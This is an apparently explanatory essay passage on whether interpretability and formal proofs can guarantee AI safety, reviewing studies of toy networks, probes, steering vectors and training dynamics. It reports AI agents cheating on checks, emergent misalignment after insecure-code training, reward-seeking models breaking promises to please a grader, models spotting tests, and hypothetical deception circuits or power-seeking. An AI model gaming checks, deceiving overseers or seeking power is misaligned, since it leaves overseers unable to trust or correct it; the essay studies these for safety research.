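Understanding the AI has a larger role in Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that ordinary code could do what a trained network does just as efficiently. They would therefore train a network, use AI-powered interpretability tools to extract what it has learned, and rewrite this as code. The code would come with a proof that it meets a specification, and powerful hardware would run only code that has such a proof. They would not deploy the original network, because the insides of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily.

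A mistake in the extraction need not make this plan unsafe. If the tools misread the network, the new code may work badly, but it still needs its own proof. The explanation does not have to be complete, as long as it captures enough to be useful.

Code extracted from a network may capture only part of what the network can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that a physicist can typically program an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one they use to recognize their own mother. A language model's ability to give sensible advice may be similarly hard to write as code. When Gross and colleagues wrote, another group had used ideas from interpretability to turn networks into programs automatically, but only for tiny networks.

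Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. They acknowledge that a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalize, and suggest starting with easier ones, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Extracting the network's algorithm does not produce the specification.

### Mars landers, viruses and people

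The main objection to both proposals is that proofs apply to mathematical descriptions, and no description of the world is good enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the lander would land. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so about 80% of the risk would remain even if the software were flawless.

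Dickson considers living things far harder to model than landers. To know precisely whether a new virus will harm people, we would have to simulate the virus in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says he thinks such proposals require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology."

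*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be accurate without being precise. For example, a model can correctly state that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Similarly, predicting the course of an infection may be unnecessary. It would be enough to check whether any of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, and to reject every virus for which the answer might be yes. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but no virus capable of infecting people would pass.

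This is a good answer to Dickson's argument about simulating whole bodies, although the check is beyond current capabilities, as the reply accepts. It also shows how much depends on the specification. A virus that kills wheat might pass the check, but it could cause a catastrophe without infecting anyone if it destroyed enough harvests.

A world model can also include the chance that it is wrong. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has a chance of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, then a plan proved safe within the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ over *n* steps. If *ε* is one in a million, this lower bound is about 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million. The proof assumes the value of *ε*, so someone has to justify it separately.

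Engineers can keep the number of steps small by combining a capable AI with a simple backup controller. They then have to prove only that after the next few steps the backup could still bring the system to safety. If they cannot prove it, the backup takes over. A monitor can also compare the world with the model's predictions and switch to the backup when the two diverge. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, so a monitor is useful even with a guarantee, provided it detects the model's errors while there is still time to react.

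Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a range of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe whichever one the person does. This resembles how Gross and colleagues treat the unexplained parts of a network, and it has the same drawback. If the range includes everything people might do after reading a chatbot's answer, it includes using the answer to start a war, and no useful chatbot could be proved safe. If the range is narrower, someone has to show that people will stay within it, even when a very capable AI is trying to persuade them to act outside it.

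In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asked how anyone would produce a sound model of this kind for human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. The article concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that science understands well. Securing a power grid against attack would reduce the harm that a hostile AI could do. But many of the most capable systems are used mainly to talk to people, and the proponents do not claim to have a guarantee for those systems.

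### When proofs become cheap

Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing verifiable code and proving it correct the two hardest steps of their plan, and expected AI to take over both. When they wrote, the best system they mentioned could prove 82.6% of a well-known collection of theorems that people had already proved. Their optimism on this point has turned out to be justified, since by late 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

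Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker with only 300 lines of code. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people would not have to understand the system or the proof, only the checker. So better AI provers could make understanding less necessary for a guarantee. Gross and colleagues needed to know how their networks worked to find short proofs, but an AI might find such proofs without anyone understanding the network.

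A better prover can find a proof only if a short enough one exists. If a large network's errors have no structure, such a prover may not help, though it might discover arguments too strange for people to follow. Designers who build systems to be checkable from the start are in a better position, so the plan to replace networks with code is more attractive than it was in 2023.

Making proofs easier to produce does less for the world model and the specification. Dickson argued that AI would help with proving, but that the greatest challenges come earlier, in modeling and specification. Proponents answer that AI can help there too, by drafting models, pointing out contradictions and producing examples where a specification allows something terrible. That seems plausible, and it could make experts much faster. But while a small program can find a mistake in a proof with near certainty, finding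 a mistake in a specification requires someone to notice that the theorem is not the one they needed. A hostile AI that writes both the theorem and the proof could choose a true theorem that leaves out the harm. For this reason, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* opposes fully automating the world model and calls for one that human experts can audit.

Ordinary software will probably benefit first. Engineers have already built a verified operating system core, but it took enormous effort, and AI could make such work routine. Hatfield-Dodds supports this but does not see it as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Even verified software depends on assumptions about its hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the hardware.

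Safety also depends on the people who use the system. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A launch system proven to respond only to the correct code would still have responded to anyone who entered eight zeros.

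## Experiments on whether an explanation of a network is complete

A compact proof accounts for the worst case in whatever an explanation leaves out, but explanations of large networks rarely come with a proof. Designers usually have only a list of the features and circuits they have found so far, but the first premise of the argument for sufficiency requires an explanation that covers every internal computation that produces the system's behavior. A gap in the explanation is most dangerous when designers conclude that a system is safe because they found nothing wrong with it.

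### Finding nothing dangerous

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that has examined 30% of a network's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception, although one could be in the other 70%.

Suppose that before searching, the designers thought there was a 10% chance that the network contained such a circuit, that it was equally likely to be anywhere, and that they would recognize it if they examined it. Finding nothing in 30% of the network would lower the chance only to about 7%. Finding nothing in 99% of it would lower the chance to about 0.1%. To get the chance down to one in a million, they would have to examine all but about one part in 110,000 of the network.

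In practice nobody knows how to measure coverage this neatly, and a team can also misunderstand the part it has examined. One reason is that researchers often study a proxy, which is a simpler substitute for the network. Barez and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder, for example, may rebuild a layer's activity accurately but by a different method from the network's. Similarly, a table of all 12,769 answers would match the addition network on every question, but studying it would teach researchers nothing about angles or frequencies. Because a proxy can add circuits or omit ones that the network has, a team that finds no deception circuit in the proxy cannot conclude that the network has none. The usual quality scores don't establish that a team has understood the network either, because they often fail to distinguish what a network has learned from patterns that would appear even if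 its weights were random.

A circuit can also reproduce a behavior on every test example and still be incomplete, because the network may handle unusual cases differently or have a second pathway that does the same job. In one study, researchers looked for the circuit that makes GPT-2 small, an early language model, continue a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John." The safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie points out in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that the circuit does not explain why those two names are the candidates in the first place. Segerie also mentions a network with only two layers, where researchers refined their explanation of one mechanism four times and still recovered only 86% of the network's performance, measured by its loss.

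Feature labels can also be misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers thought meant "God." Such a feature might actually respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to text with no logical connection to God. A safety team that selects features by their labels can miss one that sounds harmless but contributes to deception.

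### Networks that combine shuffles

Researchers have made mistakes of this kind even with tiny networks. There are 120 fixed rules for shuffling five cards, such as "swap the first two," and following one rule and then another always has the same effect as a single rule among the 120. Several teams trained networks with one hidden layer to take a pair of rules and output that single rule. The task has only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, and the mathematics behind it, group theory, is thoroughly understood.

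*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed the first explanation. It concluded that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies two matrices to get the matrix for the combined shuffle. The network then compares this product with every possible answer, and the correct answer gets the highest score. The rotation method for clock arithmetic is a special case in which the matrices describe rotations.

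The evidence for the explanation looked strong. Performance collapsed when the researchers deleted the parts of the network that were important according to their explanation, and held steady or improved when they deleted the parts that should have been noise. Two patterns that the theory predicted accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Keeping only those two patterns reduced the network's loss by 70%.

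In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. In their account, neurons track where particular cards go. For example, one neuron helps determine whether the first card ends up in fifth place. The first shuffle moves that card to some place, and the second shuffle moves whichever card is in some place to fifth. Each shuffle sends the neuron a number between −4 and 4 that depends on that place. The numbers cancel if the two places are the same, so if they do not cancel, the first card does not end up fifth. The 25 combinations of a card and a final place are together enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles.

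Stander and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the networks, which they described as completely reverse-engineered. But they were troubled that another team had studied the same thing and seen something different. They wrote that even in such a simple setting, it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions."

A third team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both explanations were partly right but incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues had described the values a neuron can take, but many different choices fit their description, including some that would give wrong answers.

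Both teams had missed a set of evenly spaced points, like the corners of a regular solid, that every shuffle only rearranges. In the simplest case there are five points, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. This also explained why networks learn one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size, because the smallest complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the common kind and 100 for the rare one.

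### Testing the explanations with proofs

Wu and colleagues then tried to turn the explanations into compact proofs. Their method works as follows:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Work out by how much the idealized network prefers the correct answer. Under the new explanation, the network is so symmetrical that running it on one question settles this for all of them.
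3. Calculate the most by which the real network could differ from the idealized one.
4. Count the questions on which the preference is larger than the possible difference. If the idealized network prefers the correct answer by 5 points and the difference can take away at most 3, the real network must also be right.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks, all of which answer practically every question correctly. The proofs based on cosets, the groups of shuffles in Stander and colleagues' explanation, guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. The proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for about half. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee under the new explanation did not fit it, for example because some pairs of points had no neuron. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

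The earlier teams' observations were correct, since all 100 networks have the properties they described, but their tests could not show whether anything was missing. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. An explanation that fails such a test is probably wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong or incomplete. The proofs have the opposite weakness, since a high guaranteed accuracy is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that the researchers made overly cautious assumptions.

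This episode shows that skilled researchers can believe they have completely explained a network when they have not, even in far better conditions than those for studying a language model. It does not show that incomplete explanations lead to disasters, because none of these gaps hid anything harmful and a computer can check all 14,400 answers in a couple of seconds. It also suggests that an explanation may no longer hold after a network is retrained. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starts used different selections of matrices, and the newest explanation fits one network but not another trained in the same way.

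### Neurons with one main job

Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is the most hopeful recent evidence that researchers could explain a whole language model. It revisits a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited this neuron as evidence that networks use a single neuron to represent unrelated concepts. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and noticed that they all contain a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

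Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron acquires related meanings as it learns. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself," which does not contain "iy." In another example Zvi quotes, a neuron responded to "pr," to strings of encoded text and to some Bengali. The encoded text and the Bengali also turned out to be "pr" words when decoded and translated.

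In 2023, a project at OpenAI, where Cammarata then worked, managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B put that share at about 90%, with another 7% or so having two related jobs and 2% to 4% not yet understood.

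Zvi warns against reading this as a jump from 1.7% to 90% on the same scale. The models and the criteria for success both differ. Neel Nanda was the bluntest critic, calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability." According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. Cammarata had not yet published the technical companion paper when the dispute began.

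*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the case. The researchers found that a language model's own neurons describe its activity about as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder's features do, and they used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons. If researchers can work with the neurons themselves, they have less need for a proxy that might compute things differently.

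But even the best of these figures would leave 2% to 4% of neurons unexplained, which is 20,000 to 40,000 neurons in a network with a million. A sample of 500 is also much better evidence about typical neurons than about rare ones. If 30 of GPT-2 XL's neurons took part in some harmful mechanism, the sample would have about a 95% chance of containing none of them.

Cammarata expects the remaining gaps to become easier to fill, because each neuron that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbors could be doing, as in a crossword. On this view, understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for deception. Cammarata also suggests that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

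### Harmless parts in combination

Nanda also objects that neurons that look harmless individually may do something harmful together. The Hindustan Times reports the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a mechanism may involve far more than two.

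Segerie made a similar argument in 2023 against relying on a list of all a model's features to find dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a model that would try to use them or one that merely recognizes them, just as knowing which atoms a substance contains does not tell us whether it is poisonous. A model's awareness of its own situation might be made up of features for the date, the location and what the user needs. None of these is dangerous by itself, and removing them would make the model less useful.

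Segerie also quotes Evan Hubinger's point that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. Just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may contain no plan for seizing it, but might still do so if the chance arose.

The sock and gun examples are good objections to relying on a list of parts. They do not refute the first premise, because a complete account would also cover how the parts affect one another, including the effect of the two neurons firing together. The robot in the jungle is a harder case, but it bears on the second premise, about predicting behavior in new situations.

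### The case for complete coverage

Segerie debated these questions in September 2023 with Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research. In the transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Bushnaq agrees that most published interpretability research was poor but argues that full reverse engineering is feasible. A network with more weights than training examples could memorize the examples, but it would then do badly on new ones. Bushnaq reasons that since real networks do well on new examples, the algorithm inside them must have a much shorter description than the full list of weights.

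Bushnaq compares the task to working out what a laptop is doing from a record of its transistors. Someone who could translate the record back into program code would find separate programs, made of functions that people can understand one at a time. Asking which transistor belongs to a particular program, such as the web browser, would not help.

Segerie doubted that everything in a network has a short description. Strong chess players memorize how to play certain endgames, and a chess program might do the same. Bushnaq replied that researchers could treat memorized facts as a database and focus on how the network selects which ones to retrieve.

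Bushnaq's argument gives good reason to expect a compact explanation of most of what makes a network perform well. It gives weaker reason to expect one for everything in the network, since a quirk that affects one input in a billion hardly changes how well the network does on new examples. Bushnaq also thought neurons were probably the wrong units to study, but Cammarata's results count against this. The one network Bushnaq thought researchers had probably explained correctly does clock arithmetic, and Yip and colleagues later showed that part of that explanation was missing too.

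Nanda argued in 2025 against relying on interpretability, partly because models seem to contain a long tail of odd rules, special cases and partly learned patterns alongside some clean structure. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean structure but could not be sure. Researchers also have no known correct explanation to compare theirs with, so they cannot easily tell whether they need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99%. A capable model might even learn to arrange its computations so that the available tools miss them.

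Nanda was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, because one convincing example is enough. He also made an exception for a future in which many AI systems do interpretability research, which he felt unable to forecast. AI tools already helped Cammarata interpret neurons, so the amount of work is a weaker objection than it was in 2025. Proving a negative is still difficult, because AI inspectors also need a way to tell that they have missed nothing.

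### What internal tools add to an audit

An auditor can find a flaw using an incomplete explanation if it happens to cover that flaw. Barez and colleagues describe AI agents that carry out such audits. If a model has a hidden gender bias, an agent can train a probe to check whether the model's activity contains information about gender, then use steering to alter that information and see whether the model's answers change. An agent without access to the model's internals can instead ask questions that differ only in the person's gender and compare the answers.

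So far, access to the internals seems to have helped these agents less than one might expect. Barez and colleagues report that current tools, including activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity), gave the agents no clear advantage. Astral Codex Ten likewise reports that using maps of a model's features to detect lies generally worked no better than simpler methods.

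These results are poor evidence about what a complete explanation would add, because today's tools cover only part of a model. Internal tools have also had successes, such as reading a planted trigger from a model's activity, and questioning can be less reliable if the model detects that it is being tested. But a developer who relies on an internal audit now needs evidence that it finds flaws questioning would miss, and that evidence is lacking for auditing agents.

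### Evidence that nothing important is missing

Researchers can at least say exactly where they looked. Barez and colleagues recommend that, instead of claiming "no deception circuit exists", researchers say, for example, that they found none among the connections with the top 10% of influence scores. Readers would then know which connections were not searched, though a deception circuit could still exist there.

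Bushnaq proposes a much more demanding test, which is to write a language model by hand in ordinary code, without training a network. Researchers who really understood the algorithms in a trained model could write a decent one this way. If their explanation left out something the model needs for everyday use, their program would do noticeably worse. But the program could lack a rare harmful behavior and still perform just as well in everyday use, and it might give the same answers as the network while working differently.

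To check whether two systems work in the same way, researchers can copy activity from one run into another. Suppose an explanation of the addition network says that a certain part stores the first number. Researchers run the network on 20 plus 5, copy that part's activity, and insert it while the network works on 100 plus 50. If the explanation is right, the answer should change from 37 (150 modulo 113) to 70, because the network is now adding 20 and 50. Barez and colleagues suggest using such swaps to compare a proxy with the original network and to train more faithful proxies.

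Any such test also needs a control, for example a network that the explanation does not fit. Wu and colleagues learned how little the earlier interventions had established only by trying them on one. A team that claims its method would find a deception circuit could similarly plant one in a copy of the model and check whether colleagues who do not know its location can use the method to find it.

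The most convincing evidence would be a limit, like those in compact proofs, on how much the unexplained part of a network can affect its behavior. Designers would then only have to prove that the unexplained part could not turn safe behavior into catastrophic behavior. This requirement is weaker than the first premise, and meeting it would be enough for a guarantee about the network's outputs. In proofs about whether a network's answers are correct, Wu and colleagues obtained useful limits of this kind in about a third of the time brute force takes, but for only about half of their networks.

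## Experiments on predicting behavior in new situations

The second premise of the argument for sufficiency is that designers can use their explanation of a system to predict what it will do, including in situations nobody has tried. If they could learn this from ordinary testing, they would not need the explanation.

### How little a clean test record proves

Suppose developers run a million independent tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1,000,000. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 in a million, so the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. But at that rate, a billion uses would still produce about 3,000 failures. To be equally confident that the rate is no higher than one in a billion, the developers would need about 3 billion tests without a failure.

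Current systems sometimes cheat even on much shorter tests. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security startup Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat, for example by passing a check without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. At that rate, an agent with 100 opportunities to cheat each day would cheat five or six times a week on average.

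The calculation also assumes that the system will face the same mix of situations in use as in testing. Even millions of ordinary conversations reveal little about what a model would do if it controlled a power grid. Understanding is supposed to close this gap, because an explanation of how a system works might hold in situations that the tests don't cover. Researchers have checked whether explanations that fit a network on familiar inputs still fit it on unfamiliar ones.

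### Explanations that stop working

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as completing code and handling sequences of nested brackets. They then simplified the transformers' internal activity, as researchers often do to make a model easier to study, and compared each simplified version with the original. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of data than on new ones.

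The simplified version sometimes failed on new data that the original network handled, and sometimes did better than the original. The second kind of error is more dangerous for a safety team, which could wrongly conclude from the simplified version that the original will behave well in a new situation.

Simplifying a network usually means keeping the patterns that account for most of the variation in its activity. Suppose one feature accounts for 99% of the variation and another for 1%. A version that keeps only the first will look nearly perfect but be useless for predicting anything that depends on the second. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a small network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. The network identified the easy feature perfectly when the researchers kept only the two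 strongest patterns, but it did no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four.

Researchers can also test steering vectors, which are lists of numbers they add to a model's activity to push it toward some behavior. They can compute a vector by averaging the differences in the model's activity between paired examples, one that shows the behavior and one that does not. If the vector captures how the model represents the behavior, it should also work in other settings. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that vectors often did carry over, but that for several concepts a reasonable change in the prompt made them fail.

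Whether findings from one setting carried over to another depended partly on whether the model already behaved similarly in both. This is discouraging because safety researchers worry most about models that behave differently in a new setting.

Designers may be able to predict which steering vectors will be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that a vector tends to work better if the individual differences point in similar directions and if the activity clearly separates examples with the behavior from examples without it. But these are correlations, and the measurements come from the same examples that produced the vector.

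Probes can make the same kind of error. If the lies in a probe's training examples are mostly about geography and the true statements are mostly about history, the probe may learn to detect geography instead of lying. It would then score well on similar examples but miss lies about other subjects.

The failures of these tools show that an explanation's success on familiar inputs is weak evidence that it will succeed on unfamiliar ones. They do not refute the premise, because it assumes a complete explanation and each of these tools describes only part of a network.

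### A surprise from insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and other researchers trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, further on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code. The code contained security holes that the assistant did not mention. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. But it also began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

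The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code was the same. The misalignment apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

Experts surveyed before publication did not anticipate the result, but within months a team at OpenAI had partly explained it. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature that became more active after this kind of training and that, in ordinary text, responds to morally dubious characters. Turning the feature up in the original model produced similar misbehavior, and turning it down in the retrained model reduced the misbehavior. On this account, the examples taught the model to play a morally dubious character, who would also have bad views on subjects other than code.

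This is good evidence about the mechanism, but it came only after the behavior had surprised researchers. OpenAI already had the original model's weights, and nobody had predicted the danger from them. The designers of a system that could cause a catastrophe would need the explanation before the dangerous behavior appeared.

An explanation that comes too late for one case can still help predict the next. If bad behavior spreads from one subject to others, good behavior might spread as well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, a team at OpenAI tested this by adding a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on deception and cheating. The guess was largely right, but a developer who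 knows that traits tend to spread still can't tell from that which ones will spread, or how far.

### Predicting an agent's goals from its training

Some researchers try to predict behavior from how a system learned instead of from what is inside it. Brown and Young (2026) did this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using small networks that steer an agent through a maze to an object, such as a red cross. They trained many of the agents to seek one object and then a different one. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 24 possible objects, which included a color and two shapes never used for goals in training, made 276 pairs to test.

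The agents had fairly consistent preferences when they saw two unfamiliar objects, even though nothing in their training determined what they should do. When Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, the scores correctly identified the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color. After training on a second goal, agents also kept some preference for the features of their first, and reversing the order of the two goals could change their final preferences.

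Brown and Young then built a simple model of the learning process, in which a few numbers represent how much an agent values each feature, and training adjusts them. The model predicted an agent's preferences well from the agent's training history alone, even for kinds of training that the model had not been fitted to. Brown and Young could therefore predict behavior in new situations without reverse-engineering any of the 298 agents. But the agents lived in 8 × 8 mazes. The researchers also had many similar agents to learn from, whereas nobody has a collection of AI systems that have been given power over humanity.

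### Traits that come along with success

The traits that matter in a language model are less obvious than a preference for crosses. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) studies how reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that each come with a hint from the user, and training rewards only correct answers. In the invented figures below, one round of training makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely as before and every wrong answer 0.8 times as likely.

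| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the hint | 40% | 48% |
| Correct, disagrees with the hint | 10% | 12% |
| Wrong, agrees with the hint | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong, disagrees with the hint | 40% | 32% |

The model now agrees with the hint 56% of the time instead of 50%, although training did not reward agreement itself. The increase equals the covariance of *ω* and *s*, where *ω* is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability, and *s* is 1 if the answer agrees with the hint and 0 if it does not. Here the covariance is 0.06. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. If the hints had been no better than chance, the covariance would have been zero and agreement would not have increased.

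Soubki and colleagues tried this with a real language model of about half a billion weights. They rewarded it only for correct answers and varied how often the user's hint was right. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely matched how this tendency grew.

But it matched the growth by comparing the model before and after each update, so it explained past changes more than it predicted new ones. To make a prediction, developers could check before training whether a trait tends to accompany high-scoring answers, which would suggest the direction of the first few updates, but they would have to think of the trait first. A trait that never appears in the model's answers has zero covariance with the score, so the equation can't predict something the model would do only if it had the chance to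 seize power.

Some aspects of training can be forecast. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found, across eight language models, that the main changes to the weights follow a nearly straight line. By extending the line from an early stage, the researchers could skip much of the training and keep more than 96% of the reasoning performance. However, this result is only about reasoning, and a steady early trend can be misleading. The addition network spent thousands of passes memorizing answers before it began to correctly answer questions it had not memorized.

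### Models that aim to please the grader

A model that shares its developers' goals and a model whose goal is a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Safety researchers call the second kind a reward-seeker. Training cannot easily remove it, because it does everything that training rewards.

The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model of training to suggest when training will favor reward-seeking. An AI can learn a separate trick for each task, or it can work out what the grader wants and do that. Each trick gets practice on only one task, while thinking about the grader gets practice on all of them if it carries over from task to task. So training on a greater variety of tasks should favor reward-seeking, provided that thinking about the grader improves scores on average and carries over at least as well as the tricks do. The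 essay warns against taking the details seriously, since the toy model assumes, for example, that getting better at a trick does nothing to improve reward-seeking.

Researchers doing such work hope that a few large-scale quantities govern training, even if most of the details are unpredictable. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, approaches the same problem with causal graphs, which show how a pattern of thinking leads to reward and so survives training. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a formal way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. Apollo's researchers tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. A good theory of this kind would give developers some idea of what motives a training method will produce before they choose it.

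Researchers can already measure one such motive. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, wanted to know whether versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, were reward-seekers. Their method had three steps:

1. Make two copies of the same model.
2. Train one copy on invented documents according to which the grader rewards honesty and OpenAI's leaders prefer finishing the task. Train the other copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
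3. Put both copies in a situation where they must break a promise to finish a task, and compare what they do.

An early version of the model broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The model also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers on a range of coding tasks as training went on, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others.

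This experiment separates two motives that ordinary tests cannot distinguish, and it lets researchers predict what the model will do when its grader and its developers disagree. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a model may recognize that it is being tested. Some models did, and picked the answer they thought the testers wanted.

The prediction is less helpful where there is no grader. A model that seeks approval for its own sake would have nothing to aim at, while one that sought approval only to protect some other goal would be free to pursue that goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seekers, so their measure does not distinguish them. The difference could matter enormously once no one can control the system.

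### When running a system is the only way to find out

Some researchers argue that no amount of understanding would make advanced AI predictable. They rely on the idea that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do any faster than by going through every step. Ecosystems are often irreducible because so many species and chance events affect one another. The Earth's orbit is different, since astronomers can calculate where the planet will be in the distant future without working through every step. These researchers think an AI system acting in the world resembles an ecosystem, so the most efficient way to find out what it will do in some environment is to run it in exactly that environment, and examining its weights would not be faster.

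They cite as a warning the Human Brain Project, which set out to build an accurate causal model of the brain at a planned cost of $1.6 billion and did not come close. But neuroscientists can record only a small part of a brain's activity, while the developers of a neural network can read every number in it and run copies of it as often as they like, on any input they can write down. They still cannot copy the world outside the network.

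Nobody has shown that AI systems are irreducible in the relevant sense. Pérez-Acle's result about time limits rules out a shortcut that works for every program, but a particular network might still have one. The comparison with ecosystems makes it plausible that the details of what a system does are irreducible, but it is a much weaker argument that the system's general tendencies are.

Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but its temperature and pressure obey a simple law. Ecologists cannot say which tree will fill a particular gap in a forest, but they can roughly predict the mix of species in the whole forest. For many purposes, designers want only a simple prediction of this kind. Proponents of the argument from irreducibility accept that such predictions are possible, and they prefer safety plans that rely on them, such as limiting what an AI system can do.

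The gas law works because a vast number of small effects average out. Such averaging wouldn't help predict a catastrophe that depended on one unusual decision. A correct theory of an AI system's general tendencies might still leave a small chance of such a decision, and to guarantee safety, designers would have to show how small that chance is.

### Honest until it has power

In the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that evidence can never show that an AI system is safe. A language model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or it might have learned to tell them the truth until it gains power over them at midnight on a certain date, and then to lie. Both rules lead to exactly the same behavior until that date. However many tests researchers run, infinitely many other rules will also fit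 the results, including some that would lead to disaster.

Arvan also applies this to mechanistic interpretability, because researchers observe a network's internal activity in only a tiny share of the situations it might encounter. No language model has ever had power over humanity, so researchers haven't been able to test what one would do with it. He concludes that people can get adequately aligned behavior from AI only as they get it from one another, through policing, military force and social incentives.

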